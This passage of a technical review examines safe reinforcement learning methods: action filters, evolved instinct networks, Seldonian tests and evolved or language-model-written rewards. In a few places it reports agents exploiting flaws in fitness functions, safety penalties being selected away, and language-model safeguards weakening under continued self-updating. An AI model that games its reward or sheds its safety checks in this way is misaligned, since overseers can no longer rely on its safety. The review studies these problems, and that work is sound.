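| FrozenLake, 32 × 32 | run-time assurance | 1 | 0.54 | 0.0 | 366 |
| FrozenLake, 32 × 32 | mask | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 266 |
| Knapsack, 50 items | run-time assurance | 103 | 95 | 102 | 304 |
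| Knapsack, 50 items | mask | 103 | 94 | 103 | 22 |

On the largest FrozenLake grid with run-time assurance, PPO took only safe actions and never reached the goal.

Robinette and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm trained 55 times faster on average. The speedup was largest on the 8 × 8 FrozenLake grid with run-time assurance, where the genetic algorithm took about 5.5 seconds and PPO more than five hours. The figure of 55 is the geometric mean of six group averages, one for each combination of task family and filter. The geometric mean of all 24 comparisons is about 32, because half of them are CartPole tasks, where the speedup was smallest.

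### Was the comparison fair?

The two methods had different stopping rules. PPO could stop early once its average reward over 30 training steps reached the full score, while the genetic algorithm could stop once its best policy's fitness averaged the full score over 30 generations. Suppose each of the 30 policies earns the full score in only one episode out of five. There would then be about a 96% chance that at least one policy reached it in every one of 30 generations, so the search would stop with a population of unreliable policies. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that the genetic algorithm has to use the maximum because mutation produces poor policies in every generation.

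Fitness was also based on a single episode, as was the choice of the final controller, so a mediocre policy could be selected by luck. This may help explain some of the low returns over the 500 test episodes.

The speed comparison measured time in seconds on one computer, with default settings for PPO and no tuning of the genetic algorithm. Robinette and colleagues do not report how many episodes each method used, so the comparison does not show which needs fewer. The genetic algorithm could use up to 15,000 episodes during evolution. On a physical robot, where episodes take much longer than calculations, the genetic algorithm's speed advantage could shrink or disappear.

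The researchers trained both methods with five random seeds but picked one seed at random and tested only its controllers. The reported spread therefore measures variation between test episodes and provides little evidence about whether another training run would produce an equally safe controller.

The safety measure is also coarse. Robinette and colleagues define a controller as safe if it meets the safety condition at every step of an episode, but they report the percentage of safe actions. Over 500 CartPole episodes of 200 steps each, a result with nearly 50 unsafe actions would still round to 100.0% safe. Their plots show masked PPO crossing the limit at b = 1.25, although the results table gives 100.0% for that setting.

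Most importantly, Robinette and colleagues do not say whether the filter was on during the test, so it is unclear whether the safe-action rates describe the policies or mainly the filter. The 96.1% figure does not show that the filter was off, because a filter can fail even when it is on. They describe the cart's monitor as checking only the predicted next state, so a cart already moving quickly near the limit may cross it whichever way the controller pushes. The pendulum monitor looks up to 100 steps ahead to avoid this problem.

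### Separating the policy from the filter

With a perfect filter, even randomly initialised networks would take only safe actions before any selection. Finding out what selection contributed requires testing the surviving policies with the filter off.

Hamilton and colleagues used gradient-based training on 880 agents with different filters and penalties, then tested each agent with its filter on and off. One task was to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions while obeying a speed limit. PPO agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. When each intervention by the filter carried a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version with the penalty, the agents did about as well with the filter off (92%) as with it on (89%). Agents trained on a pendulum task never became dependent on the filter.

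A penalty for using the filter therefore reduces dependence but does not reliably prevent it. Hamilton and colleagues also found that results varied with the random seed, which makes testing a single seed riskier. Some of the agents that did best with the filter off had trained without one and been penalized for each actual violation. Agents can be trained this way only where violations during training do no harm.

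We cannot tell from these results how much an evolved policy would depend on its filter. Robinette and colleagues observe that controllers evolved with a tighter CartPole limit stayed nearer the centre. Selection could have caused this, but so could a filter that was on during the test. A clearer experiment would evolve policies with and without the filter, and with and without the penalty, then test them all with the filter off. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter and the penalty together from a gradient-trained controller. The state norm, which grows as the system moves away from its target, rose from 2.95 to 5.81 on CartPole and from 2.33 to 6.99 on a quadrotor, but removing either or both could have caused the increase.

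A policy's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter stays on whenever the robot operates. But the filter covers only the hazards its designers wrote into it, so a penalty for triggering it does not select against policies that run into other hazards.

### Checking a policy in specified situations

Test episodes cover only the situations that the policy happens to reach. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also check what the policy would do in situations that the designers describe. Their method, Safety-Oriented Search, interrupts the training of a gradient learner at regular intervals:

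1. During training, the algorithm stores the states in which the learner incurred a cost.
2. At each interruption, it makes several mutated copies of the learner.
3. The learner and its copies run for a number of episodes, and the algorithm records their average return and cost.
4. It keeps the copies whose return is at least as high as the learner's and whose cost is no higher.
5. It estimates how often each remaining policy, including the learner, would break a set of written rules. The policy with the fewest estimated violations continues training as the learner.

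Marchesini and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots move among hazards. They wrote three rules, one of which required the robot to turn left or move backward if hazards were too close in front and on the right. The violation rate is the share of the situations covered by a rule in which the policy breaks it. For example, a policy that moved forward in 3% of the situations covered by this rule would have a violation rate of 0.03.

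Formal verification can establish such a rate by calculating the range of outputs a network can produce for a range of inputs, but this takes too long to repeat throughout training. Marchesini and colleagues instead run the network on a sample of inputs and take the smallest and largest outputs as the range. With 60 samples, their estimate was within 0.5% of the formal result and was more than 70 times faster to compute. However, a sample can miss the most extreme outputs, so a policy that breaks a rule only for a narrow set of inputs could still receive a violation rate of zero.

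Across ten training runs per algorithm, the method earned returns similar to unconstrained PPO's, and by the end of training its costs were similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty to enforce a limit, often learned to stand still or drive in circles.

Marchesini and colleagues took the cost that their own method, Safety-Oriented Search, had reached and used it as the limit for the constrained methods. This is a reasonable way to compare returns at a similar cost, but it does not test whether Safety-Oriented Search can meet a limit chosen in advance. The method has no limit, and it never accepts a lower measured return in exchange for a lower cost. If the learner were policy C from the torque example, with a return of 7,500 and a cost of 0.90, neither A nor D could replace it, although both are within the limit of 0.4.

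The three rules covered nearly 99% of the unsafe states that the robots visited, but writing such rules requires knowledge of the robot. Marchesini and colleagues could not easily write rules for Doggo, a more complex robot, without knowing how it moves, and they ran the method on it without this check. They warn that a badly written rule could lead to undesired behaviour.

### What "safe mutation" limits

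Safety-Oriented Search makes its copies with an operator called safe mutation. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced operators with this name to solve a problem with mutating large networks. Adding random noise to thousands of weights usually destroys what a network can already do, because a small change to one weight can have a large effect while the same change to another has almost none.

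Their solution is to measure how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight and divide the noise by that sensitivity. For a weight w, one version of the measure is

s = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) · Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂w| )² )

where x₁ to x_I are observations recorded while the parent was acting, and yₖ is the network's k-th output. Suppose a change of 1 in the first weight moves the output by 10, while a change of 1 in the second moves it by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to each would move the output by 1 and 0.01. Dividing by the sensitivities turns the two changes into 0.01 and 1, and each then moves the output by 0.1. No extra episodes are necessary, because the calculation reuses recorded observations. In a maze task with a 16-layer network, this was the only operator of those Lehman and colleagues tested that found a solution in all 20 runs.

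Bodnar, Day and Lió (2020), in *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, extended Khadka and Tumer's hybrid with a version that takes less computation. They called it proximal mutation because the child's behaviour stays close to the parent's. In one example with Ant, a four-legged robot, ordinary noise produced a child with a return of −187, while proximal mutation of the same parent produced one with a return of 5,496, about 600 more than the parent's. They measured only reward, so their experiments provide no evidence about harm.

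"Safe" here means the child acts much like its parent in the recorded situations. If the parent drives through the hazard, a safe mutation will probably produce a child that does too. The operator also does not limit changes in situations the parent never encountered, such as the floor robot's response at b if the parent has always avoided that square.

Marchesini and colleagues adapted the operator by measuring sensitivity only in states where the learner had incurred a cost. They intended this to make the search try different actions near hazards. But the formula still divides random noise by a sensitivity. This controls how much behaviour changes in those states but doesn't indicate which action would be safer, so selection has to find the changes that help.

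The adaptation made a difference in the one task for which Marchesini and colleagues report this comparison. Versions that used ordinary noise, or measured sensitivity in arbitrary states, had lower returns and higher costs than PPO alone. This result also weakens their claim that in the worst case their method matches the learner alone. They argue that a copy takes over only if it scores at least as well, but a copy can do so by luck over a limited number of episodes, and testing the copies uses episodes that could have gone into training.

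### Returning no policy at all

The algorithms described so far always return a policy, even if none of the candidates is good enough. In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) propose a design that can return no policy. They call it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designers define a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g(π) ≤ 0 means that policy π is acceptable. They also choose δ, the highest probability they will accept that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy.

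The algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses only the first part to search for a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the designers of the floor robot will accept a policy that enters b in fewer than 1% of episodes, and set δ at 5%. One valid test is to run the candidate for 299 new episodes and reject it if it enters b even once. A candidate that enters b in 1% of episodes would pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

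The search can be a genetic algorithm, because the guarantee comes from the test, regardless of how the algorithm found the candidate. If selection favours policies that scored well in their fitness episodes only by luck, those policies will usually fail the test on new episodes, and the algorithm will more often return no policy. Designers therefore need a fallback, such as an existing controller.

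The guarantee covers only the behaviour that g measures, under the conditions in which the designers collected the test data. It also applies to only one test. If a candidate fails and the designers search again, then test the new candidate with the starting conditions and random events from the same 299 episodes, the new candidate is not independent of the test, and the 5% figure may not hold.

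## Evolved safeguards that later learning cannot change

Designers can only write an action filter for hazards they can describe in advance. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, evolve the safeguard instead. Their agent has a policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, and a second neural network, the instinct, whose weights only evolution changes. The instinct receives the same observations as the policy and can override its actions. They compare it to inborn behaviour in animals, such as rats avoiding a compound in carnivore urine. The instinct should protect the agent from hazards it could enter through random exploration while learning a new task.

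### How the two networks share control

For each direction of movement, the policy network proposes an action a_p. The instinct network outputs an action of its own, a_i, and a number s between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out

a = s · a_p + (1 − s) · a_i

When s is 1 the policy has full control, and when s is 0 the instinct does.

Suppose an agent can move up to 0.1 units in each direction per step, and a hazard lies just to its right. The policy proposes moving 0.08 to the right. The instinct outputs s = 0.1 and an action of −0.05, a move to the left. The agent moves 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.037, so it backs away from the hazard. Even if the policy proposed the largest possible move to the right, the result would be −0.035. But if s were 0.5, that largest move would give 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.025, and the agent would move towards the hazard.

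Reinforcement learning cannot change s or a_i for a given observation, but it can change what the policy proposes. The algorithm updates the policy based on the policy's proposed action, although the reward depends on the mixed action. The policy can therefore learn to counteract the instinct more strongly wherever s leaves it enough influence and doing so increases the reward.

### Evolution outside, learning inside

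Grbic and Risi tested the idea on a flat area with four hazard zones. The agent starts in the centre and has to reach one of four goals, which lie in the four diagonal directions. It senses its own coordinates and, through eight range-finders, how close the hazards are. It cannot sense the goal, so it has to adapt its policy using the rewards. Its reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal, with a further −10 if it is in a hazard zone.

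An outer loop runs a genetic algorithm on a population of 480 candidates. Each candidate consists of starting weights for the policy, the amount of noise in its actions, a learning rate and the weights of the instinct. An inner loop tests each candidate on all four goals. For each goal:

1. The policy starts with the candidate's inherited weights.
2. The agent explores for 2,000 steps, returning to the centre whenever it reaches the goal or has taken 20 steps. The algorithm adds up the penalties for entering hazards.
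3. PPO, the gradient method from the filter experiments, updates the policy's weights. The instinct stays the same.
4. The agent makes one more attempt without noise. The algorithm adds the return from this attempt, along with the penalties from exploration, to the candidate's fitness.
5. The algorithm discards the policy's updated weights.

The best 10% of candidates become parents, and their offspring are copies with random noise added to the weights and learning rate. Because fitness includes the penalties from exploration, selection favours candidates that stay out of the hazards while learning. A fitness score based only on the final attempt would not count violations made during exploration.

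### Why the algorithm discards what the policy learned

Grbic and Risi rely on the Baldwin effect, which Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Offspring inherit only their parents' starting weights, whereas under Lamarckian inheritance they would inherit the learned weights. Learning still influences evolution, because candidates whose starting weights help them learn score higher and leave more offspring.

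*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) compares Lamarckian and Baldwinian inheritance on a simulated cheetah. In one task, the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. With Lamarckian inheritance, it ended up only running backwards. With Baldwinian inheritance, which reset the weights before each episode, it learned to run in whichever direction the episode required. These results come from only two evolutionary runs with each form of inheritance. In another task, the target speed rose by 0.2 from one episode to the next, so the weights learned in one episode were a good starting point for the next, and Lamarckian inheritance did better.

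The navigation task is more like the direction task, because weights that take the agent to one corner are a poor start for reaching the opposite one. Resetting the policy makes evolution select for starting weights from which the agent can learn to reach any of the four goals.

In the second part of the Baldwin effect, selection favours agents that are born with the right behaviour when conditions stay the same, because learning takes time and involves mistakes. In the navigation task the hazards stay the same and the goals change, so one would expect agents to evolve to avoid the hazards from birth and keep learning the route. Fernando and colleagues cite an earlier finding that too much learning can slow the evolution of inborn behaviour, because an agent that learns well from any starting point gains little from a better one. Penalising violations during exploration helps, since a violation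 then lowers fitness even if the agent later learns to avoid the hazard.

However, the algorithm does not require evolution to store this avoidance in the instinct. The policy's starting weights also evolve, and fitness measures only how the two networks perform together.

### Results of the navigation experiment

Grbic and Risi report averages over 20 repetitions, with the standard deviation after each:

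| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 ± 0.2 | −3.9 ± 1.5 |
| Evolved starting weights, no instinct in evolution or testing | 0.03 ± 0.16 | −11.3 ± 10.4 |
| Random starting weights, no instinct | 75.9 ± 48.3 | −13.3 ± 2.4 |
| Evolved policy after removing its instinct | 8.6 ± 2.0 | −8.2 ± 0.37 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 ± 6.6 | −13.7 ± 2.2 |

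The distance score adds up the agent's negative distance from the goal over an attempt, so a score nearer to zero is better. An agent that stayed in the centre for all 20 steps would score about −12.7.

The evolved pair had 0.05 violations, against 75.9 for reinforcement learning from scratch. But the learner that started from scratch received only one update, based on 4,000 steps of experience, while the evolved pair came from many generations that had practised on the same goals and hazards. The comparison shows the benefit of that preparation but does not isolate the instinct's contribution.

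The agents with evolved starting weights but no instinct had the same kind of preparation and just 0.03 violations. The instinct therefore helped the agents reach the goals but did not make them safer than evolution alone had. Without it, the average distance score was only slightly better than that of an agent that never moved. The large standard deviation suggests that some of these agents got close to a goal while others ended up far from it.

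The size of the penalty may explain why agents could do well by avoiding hazards and neglecting the goal. An agent loses 10 points for one step in a hazard, while improving the distance score from −12.7 to −3.9 gains only 8.8. A candidate therefore gains more from avoiding a single violation than from learning to reach a goal. In the evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi show in detail, the agents first learned to avoid the hazards without reaching any goal, and later learned to approach the goals safely. The instinct seems to have helped evolution get past the first stage. In a version of the task without hazards, evolution found good agents faster without the instinct, probably because it had only one network to optimise.

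### How much protection the instinct provides by itself

When Grbic and Risi removed the instinct from an evolved pair, violations rose from 0.05 to 8.6, still far below 75.9. The policy had therefore evolved to avoid many hazards without the instinct. The distance score also worsened, from −3.9 to −8.2, so the instinct was helping with navigation as well as safety. A map of the instinct's output shows that it adds a push to the policy's actions across the whole area, and that the direction of the push changes near the hazards.

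Later learning can overwrite whatever avoidance evolution put in the policy, and the policy might also start producing actions that the instinct had never had to correct. The test allowed only one update after evolution, so it does not show how safe the policy and instinct would remain together through long training on a new task.

Pairing the evolved instinct with a random policy is an extreme version of this problem. In Grbic and Risi's test, this agent had 33.4 violations, 56% fewer than a random policy without an instinct. The instinct alone therefore steered the random policy away from hazards only some of the time, although they write that it can do so. The agent also failed to approach the goals and scored −13.7.

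Even the 56% reduction may overstate what the instinct learned about hazards. Before evolution, s averages about 0.5, so an untrained instinct roughly halves the policy's moves. Smaller random moves may keep the agent nearer to the centre and away from the hazards. Grbic and Risi do not report a test of a random policy with an untrained instinct, which would show how much of the reduction comes from smaller moves.

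The experiment also doesn't show what the instinct responds to. The instinct receives the agent's coordinates as well as the range-finder readings, and the hazards were in the same places throughout evolution and testing. It could have evolved to turn away when the range-finders detect a hazard nearby, or to turn at particular coordinates. Only the first would still work if the hazards moved, so moving them after evolution would distinguish the two.

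### Transferring an instinct to a new policy

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, designed an instinct to work with policies it had not encountered in training. They explain that the earlier instinct did not need the policy's proposed action as an input because it had evolved to rely on its policy behaving in a particular way near hazards. The new instinct receives the proposed action and uses a single mixing number, m, for all directions of movement.

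They also replaced evolution with gradient-based training, because running a full learning process for every candidate takes a lot of computation. They first trained a policy to reach goals in an area with no hazards. They then added 24 hazards, froze the policy and trained the instinct to correct it. At each step the instinct received the reward

r = (1 − 100h) · m · p · 15

where h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard and 0 otherwise, and p is its progress towards the goal. Suppose m is 0.8 and p is 0.01. The reward is 0.12 outside a hazard and −11.88 inside one. Because a larger m increases the reward for safe progress, the instinct also learns to leave the policy alone when there is no danger.

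This formula measures safety imperfectly. If the agent moves away from the goal while in a hazard, p is negative, and multiplying it by −99 gives a positive reward. The instinct also receives almost no penalty for a collision when m is close to 0 and it has nearly full control. Grbic and Risi do not discuss these cases. The instinct still learned to avoid hazards, perhaps because the frozen policy usually headed towards the goal.

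They then froze the instinct and paired it with a randomly initialised policy on two new tasks: pressing the correct button among eight randomly placed hazards, and crossing a grid of 20 hazards to push a box to a target. Two baselines had no instinct. One started from random weights, and the other from a policy already trained on the goal task with hazards. Grbic and Risi penalised all the agents for entering hazards and chose the size of the penalty to suit the baselines.

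Agents with the instinct entered hazards far less often during training than either baseline. On the button task, the median over ten training runs was 608 steps in a hazard. Each run had about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, which works out to roughly one hazard step per 106 episodes. These agents moved more cautiously and earned slightly less task reward than the baselines on the button task, and about the same on the pushing task.

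These results are better evidence of transfer than the 2020 ablation, because the policy, the task and the hazard layout were all new. But the hazards were of the same kind and produced the same sensor signals, so the instinct did not have to recognise a new danger. This instinct was also trained with gradients, so the experiment cannot show whether an evolved one would transfer as well. Grbic and Risi call for better guarantees that instincts will generalise to other tasks, and for a more predictable trade-off between safety and performance.

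*Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) describes a later, larger project by HRL Laboratories, which used an instinct network as one of 11 learning components in a simulated driving system. The engineers trained the instinct alongside an aggressive driver, which caused many collisions for it to learn from. The full system had to drive a car and a motorcycle in different weather, sometimes in the opposite lane. It did better than an earlier system with eight components, but the instinct was only one of the three new components. Three follow-up experiments removed or adjusted other parts, so none of them isolated the instinct's effect. The engineers left the instinct out of a final test in grid mazes, some with lava or moving obstacles, because they had not trained it for that setting.

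### Does it help to keep a safeguard fixed?

Neither of Grbic and Risi's papers tests an instinct that reinforcement learning can keep changing, so they do not show how much safety depends on freezing the instinct.

*SafeEvolve* (2026) makes a similar comparison with language-model agents. Its safeguards are written skills, derived from the agents' experience, that guide the model from outside its weights. The researchers trained the model with these skills either fixed or still being updated, then measured harmful behaviour with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a lower score is better. Qwen3.5-4B scored 12.27 with fixed skills and 27.02 with updated ones. Qwen3-4B scored 15.47 and 41.04, and its refusal score fell from 71.93 to 6.29. Continued updating made the safeguard much weaker in both models, though written skills may respond to updates differently from the weights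 of an instinct network.

Another option is to let learning change the whole network but discourage changes to the parts that matter for safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) identifies the parts of a language model that produce refusals and penalises changes in how they work during further training. This training is called "self-evolution", but the safeguard comes from the model's earlier safety training. Without the penalty, the safety score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 99.04% to 69.85%. With it, safety stayed above 95% and the model's abilities improved just as much. Using a separate model to penalise unsafe outputs preserved safety less well and seemed to interfere with learning the task.

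## Evolving the reward from which the agent learns

An instinct network overrides the policy's actions, but the policy can partly undo this protection by learning to output stronger actions. Evolution can instead set the reward, so that the policy itself learns to avoid hazards. This requires a way to compare candidate rewards.

### A search over rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto gave this problem its standard form in 2009 and 2010. It is known as the optimal reward problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restate it with four parts: a model of the world, a set of possible rewards, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function F that scores any finished policy. If A(R) is the policy that the algorithm reaches when it trains on the reward R, the task is to find the R that will

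maximise F(A(R))

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate reward. An outer search then compares the trained policies by F, which the agent never receives, and generates new rewards. Each candidate therefore requires a training run.

F itself can be a poor reward because it often gives no feedback until the task is complete, and the agent may never get that far. Using F would be simpler, and it would be the best choice if the learning algorithm always found the best policy. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Training on the completion signal alone gave a score of 0.00. The benchmark's hand-written reward, which also gives feedback along the way, gave 0.12, and a reward from the paper's search gave 1.00.

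A(R) also depends on how the agent trains. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently with a different learning algorithm or settings. A penalty that kept robots out of a hazard during the search may therefore fail if a new robot trains for longer.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot forbid anything

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, guides a learner without changing which policy is best. The designers, or an evolutionary search, assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each step's reward then gains the term

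γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much less each later step counts. In an episode of two steps, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels. In a longer episode, the potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

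Suppose arrival on the six-square floor adds 12 instead of 10. The route through the hazard at b now returns 10 and the detour returns 8. Suppose also that γ is 1 and the designers try to keep the robot out of b by giving that square a potential of −5 and every other square a potential of zero. The robot loses 5 when it enters b and gets 5 back when it leaves, so the route through the hazard still returns 10. If the designers instead subtract a penalty of 3 for entering b, the robot doesn't get it back on leaving, so that route returns 7 and the detour becomes the better choice.

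A low potential at b may still delay the robot's discovery of the shortcut, so a robot whose training ends early might take the detour. More training would remove that protection. However, an evolved potential cannot make a harmful policy the best one if it was not already the best. Bai and colleagues describe one such search by Elfwing and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to evolve the weights of a potential, along with learning settings, for agents that capture food.

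Most recent systems search a wider space of rewards. For example, the rewards that a language model wrote for *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) are generally not potential-based. Such rewards can rule out a route, but they can also make a bad route the one that earns the most reward.

### How selection can remove a penalty

Suppose evolution searches over the size of the penalty for entering b. As before, the trained robot takes the detour only if the penalty is above 2. If fitness depends only on speed, measured for example by how many of the robot's six moves are left unused, the hazard route scores 4 and the detour scores 2, so selection removes every penalty large enough to make the robot take the detour.

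Fitness might instead count only whether the robot arrives within six moves. Both routes then score the same, so a penalty of 3 neither helps nor hurts fitness, and selection does not stop mutation from lowering it below 2. Large penalties can still reduce fitness because they interfere with learning. With a penalty of 20, the shortcut returns −10, which is worse than the −6 for six moves that lead nowhere. Until the robot happens to find the detour, training pushes it away from the shortcut, the only route to the goal it has found. If training is short, fewer of these robots arrive, and selection favours smaller penalties.

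The designers could subtract a penalty from the speed score for each entry into b, but the penalty would also have to exceed 2, so they would still be guessing a coefficient. They can avoid guessing by discarding every reward whose trained robot enters b.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about software agents that redesign themselves. Variants that keep their safety modules respond more slowly and reject more requests, so a fitness function that measures only performance penalizes them. A variant that exploits a flaw in the fitness function passes the exploit on to all its descendants.

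### From inherited evaluators to evolved reward weights

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) reviews the early work. In Ackley and Littman's 1991 system, each agent inherited two neural networks: an evaluation network that turned the agent's situation into a reward, and an action network that learned from that reward. Like Grbic and Risi's instinct, the evaluation network changed only between generations, but it influenced the agent's behaviour through learning instead of overriding its actions.

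Singh and colleagues made the fitness function explicit in a 2009 study. For a given fitness function and set of environments, they searched exhaustively through the parameters of a reward. The reward that led to the highest fitness could differ from the fitness function.

Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of possible rewards grows. In 2010, Niekum and colleagues replaced it with genetic programming, using crossover and mutation to evolve small programs that each computed a reward. In 2019, Faust and colleagues evolved only the parameters of the standard rewards for simulated control tasks.

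Training a new agent for every candidate takes a lot of computing time. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, saves time by changing the settings while the agents learn. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the algorithm compares an agent that is ready with another chosen at random. The worse agent copies the better one's network weights and settings, and the algorithm adds noise to the copied settings.

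These settings can include the weights of an agent's internal rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues used the method in 2018 to train teams for a first-person game of capture the flag. Each agent had its own rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and selection depended on which agents won.

If fitness measures speed of arrival, a robot with a penalty of 3 will lose to one with no penalty. The losing robot then copies the other's missing penalty and its network weights, including the habit of crossing b. If noise later raises the penalty above 2, the robot still has to unlearn that habit, whereas a search that trains each robot from scratch would not carry it over. Bai and colleagues also warn that population-based training can lose "late bloomers", agents that improve slowly at first. A penalty that makes early learning harder is likely to produce such agents. A later version of the method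 also considers how fast each agent is improving.

Muszyński and colleagues' own experiment shows that an evolved reward may be only loosely related to its goal. An agent played the video game Pong, and each candidate reward assigned 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's own paddle. There were therefore eight possible rewards. After every million steps of training, the algorithm tested each agent, removed the worst reward for each of three goals and added new ones. For winning, the surviving reward was 1 when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle. For long rallies, it was 1 whenever the ball was not behind the agent's own paddle. For losing, it was always 0, because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway. Someone who saw only that agent's fitness could wrongly conclude that the reward had taught it to lose.

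### Eureka

Ma and colleagues replaced mutation with a language model that rewrites the reward's code. Their system, Eureka, works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulation and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors, and the benchmark's own measure of success scores the policy.
3. The system selects the best reward and summarises how its components and the task score changed during training.
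4. GPT-4 receives that reward and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, generating up to 400 candidate rewards. They tested the system on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. In their summary, they report that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from another. That is also 83%, so the figure in the summary seems to include ties.

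The repeated search contributed to this result. Two rounds of 16 rewards worked better than generating 32 at once without revising any. When GPT-4 received the task scores without the summary of the components, the average normalised score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%.

Eureka selects reward functions by their task score, so a safety term in the code may not do what its name suggests. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the model added an "angular velocity penalty" for an object that spins faster than 0.5. As written, the penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5, so it hardly discourages very fast spinning. A search that measures only task success will not correct such an error unless the error lowers the score.

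### A reward writer that learns from its trials

Eureka leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged, but *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model that proposes the rewards. Despite the name, its outer search uses a policy gradient instead of a genetic algorithm. A small language model proposes eight reward formulas, a separate agent trains on each, and the agents' success on validation tasks becomes the small model's reward. Over several rounds, the small model becomes more likely to propose formulas like those that worked.

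The formulas combine four measurements. For text-based household and science tasks, one is whether the agent completed the task, and the other three are how well simple rules rated its steps in the first, middle and last third of the episode. On types of household task not seen in training, agents that used the best formula from the search succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for RLVMR, which has a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, and 29.7% for agents rewarded only for completing the task. A version that chose a new formula for each stage of training reached 76.4%.

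The gains in mathematics were smaller. Agents trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 59.1% with a reward for correct answers alone and 60.9% with the staged version. Using a simple average of the four measurements as the reward lowered the score to 54.9%, because two of them rewarded formatting.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training the proposer helped. With the same number of trials on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained proposer led to a final score of 79.2%, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o prompted in Eureka's style and 76.5% for random search. These differences are fairly small for a search that trains 56 agents.

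Their measurements cover only task success. None of the four building blocks in either domain refers to harm, so the search could not have produced a penalty for it. The validation score was also noisy. The same formula scored 0.859 in one round and 0.898 in another. Even if harm slightly reduced task success, the noise would often hide the difference during selection.

### R2E and task scores

Chang and colleagues' system, R2E, is closer to a genetic algorithm. It keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts a language model in three roles. The Explorer writes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious adjustments to the best one, and the Evolver combines two rewards and mutates the result. R2E produces 16 candidates in each of five rounds and shifts from exploration to adjustment and recombination as it goes.

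Chang and colleagues tested R2E on 14 simulated robot tasks. For six of them, they report scores on a scale where the completion signal alone scores 0 and the hand-written reward scores 1. R2E averaged 2.49, against 2.15 for RF-Agent (which organises the search as a tree), 1.85 for an automated version of REvolve (which normally relies on human feedback) and 1.46 for Eureka. More than half of R2E's total comes from the cabinet task, where the hand-written reward did very badly. Without that task, R2E's lead is much smaller, with averages of about 1.36, 1.26, 1.19 and 1.13 in the same order. R2E also had the highest average success rate on the other eight tasks.

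R2E's instructions to the language model mention safety several times, and they tell the Guardian to prevent reward hacking and allow it to add small safety terms. In one task, where two robot hands lift a pot, the Guardian capped the reward for upward speed, and Chang and colleagues say that such changes prevent exploitation. However, a new reward replaces one of the best five only if its task score is higher than the lowest score among them, so a safety term that lowers the task score too much will not be kept. The main results report task scores and no separate measure of safety, so they do not show whether the Guardian's changes made the robots safer.

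### Fewer collisions and more intrusion

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports safety measures as well as task success. Its robot has to cross a 12-by-12-metre space among up to 20 simulated people, who do not react to it. To reduce the amount of training needed, the search first tests candidate rewards on recorded routes. A good reward should rank those routes in the same order as a fixed rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. The system then briefly trains small policies on the candidates, and finally trains full policies. Between rounds, a language model revises the rewards based on several performance measures.

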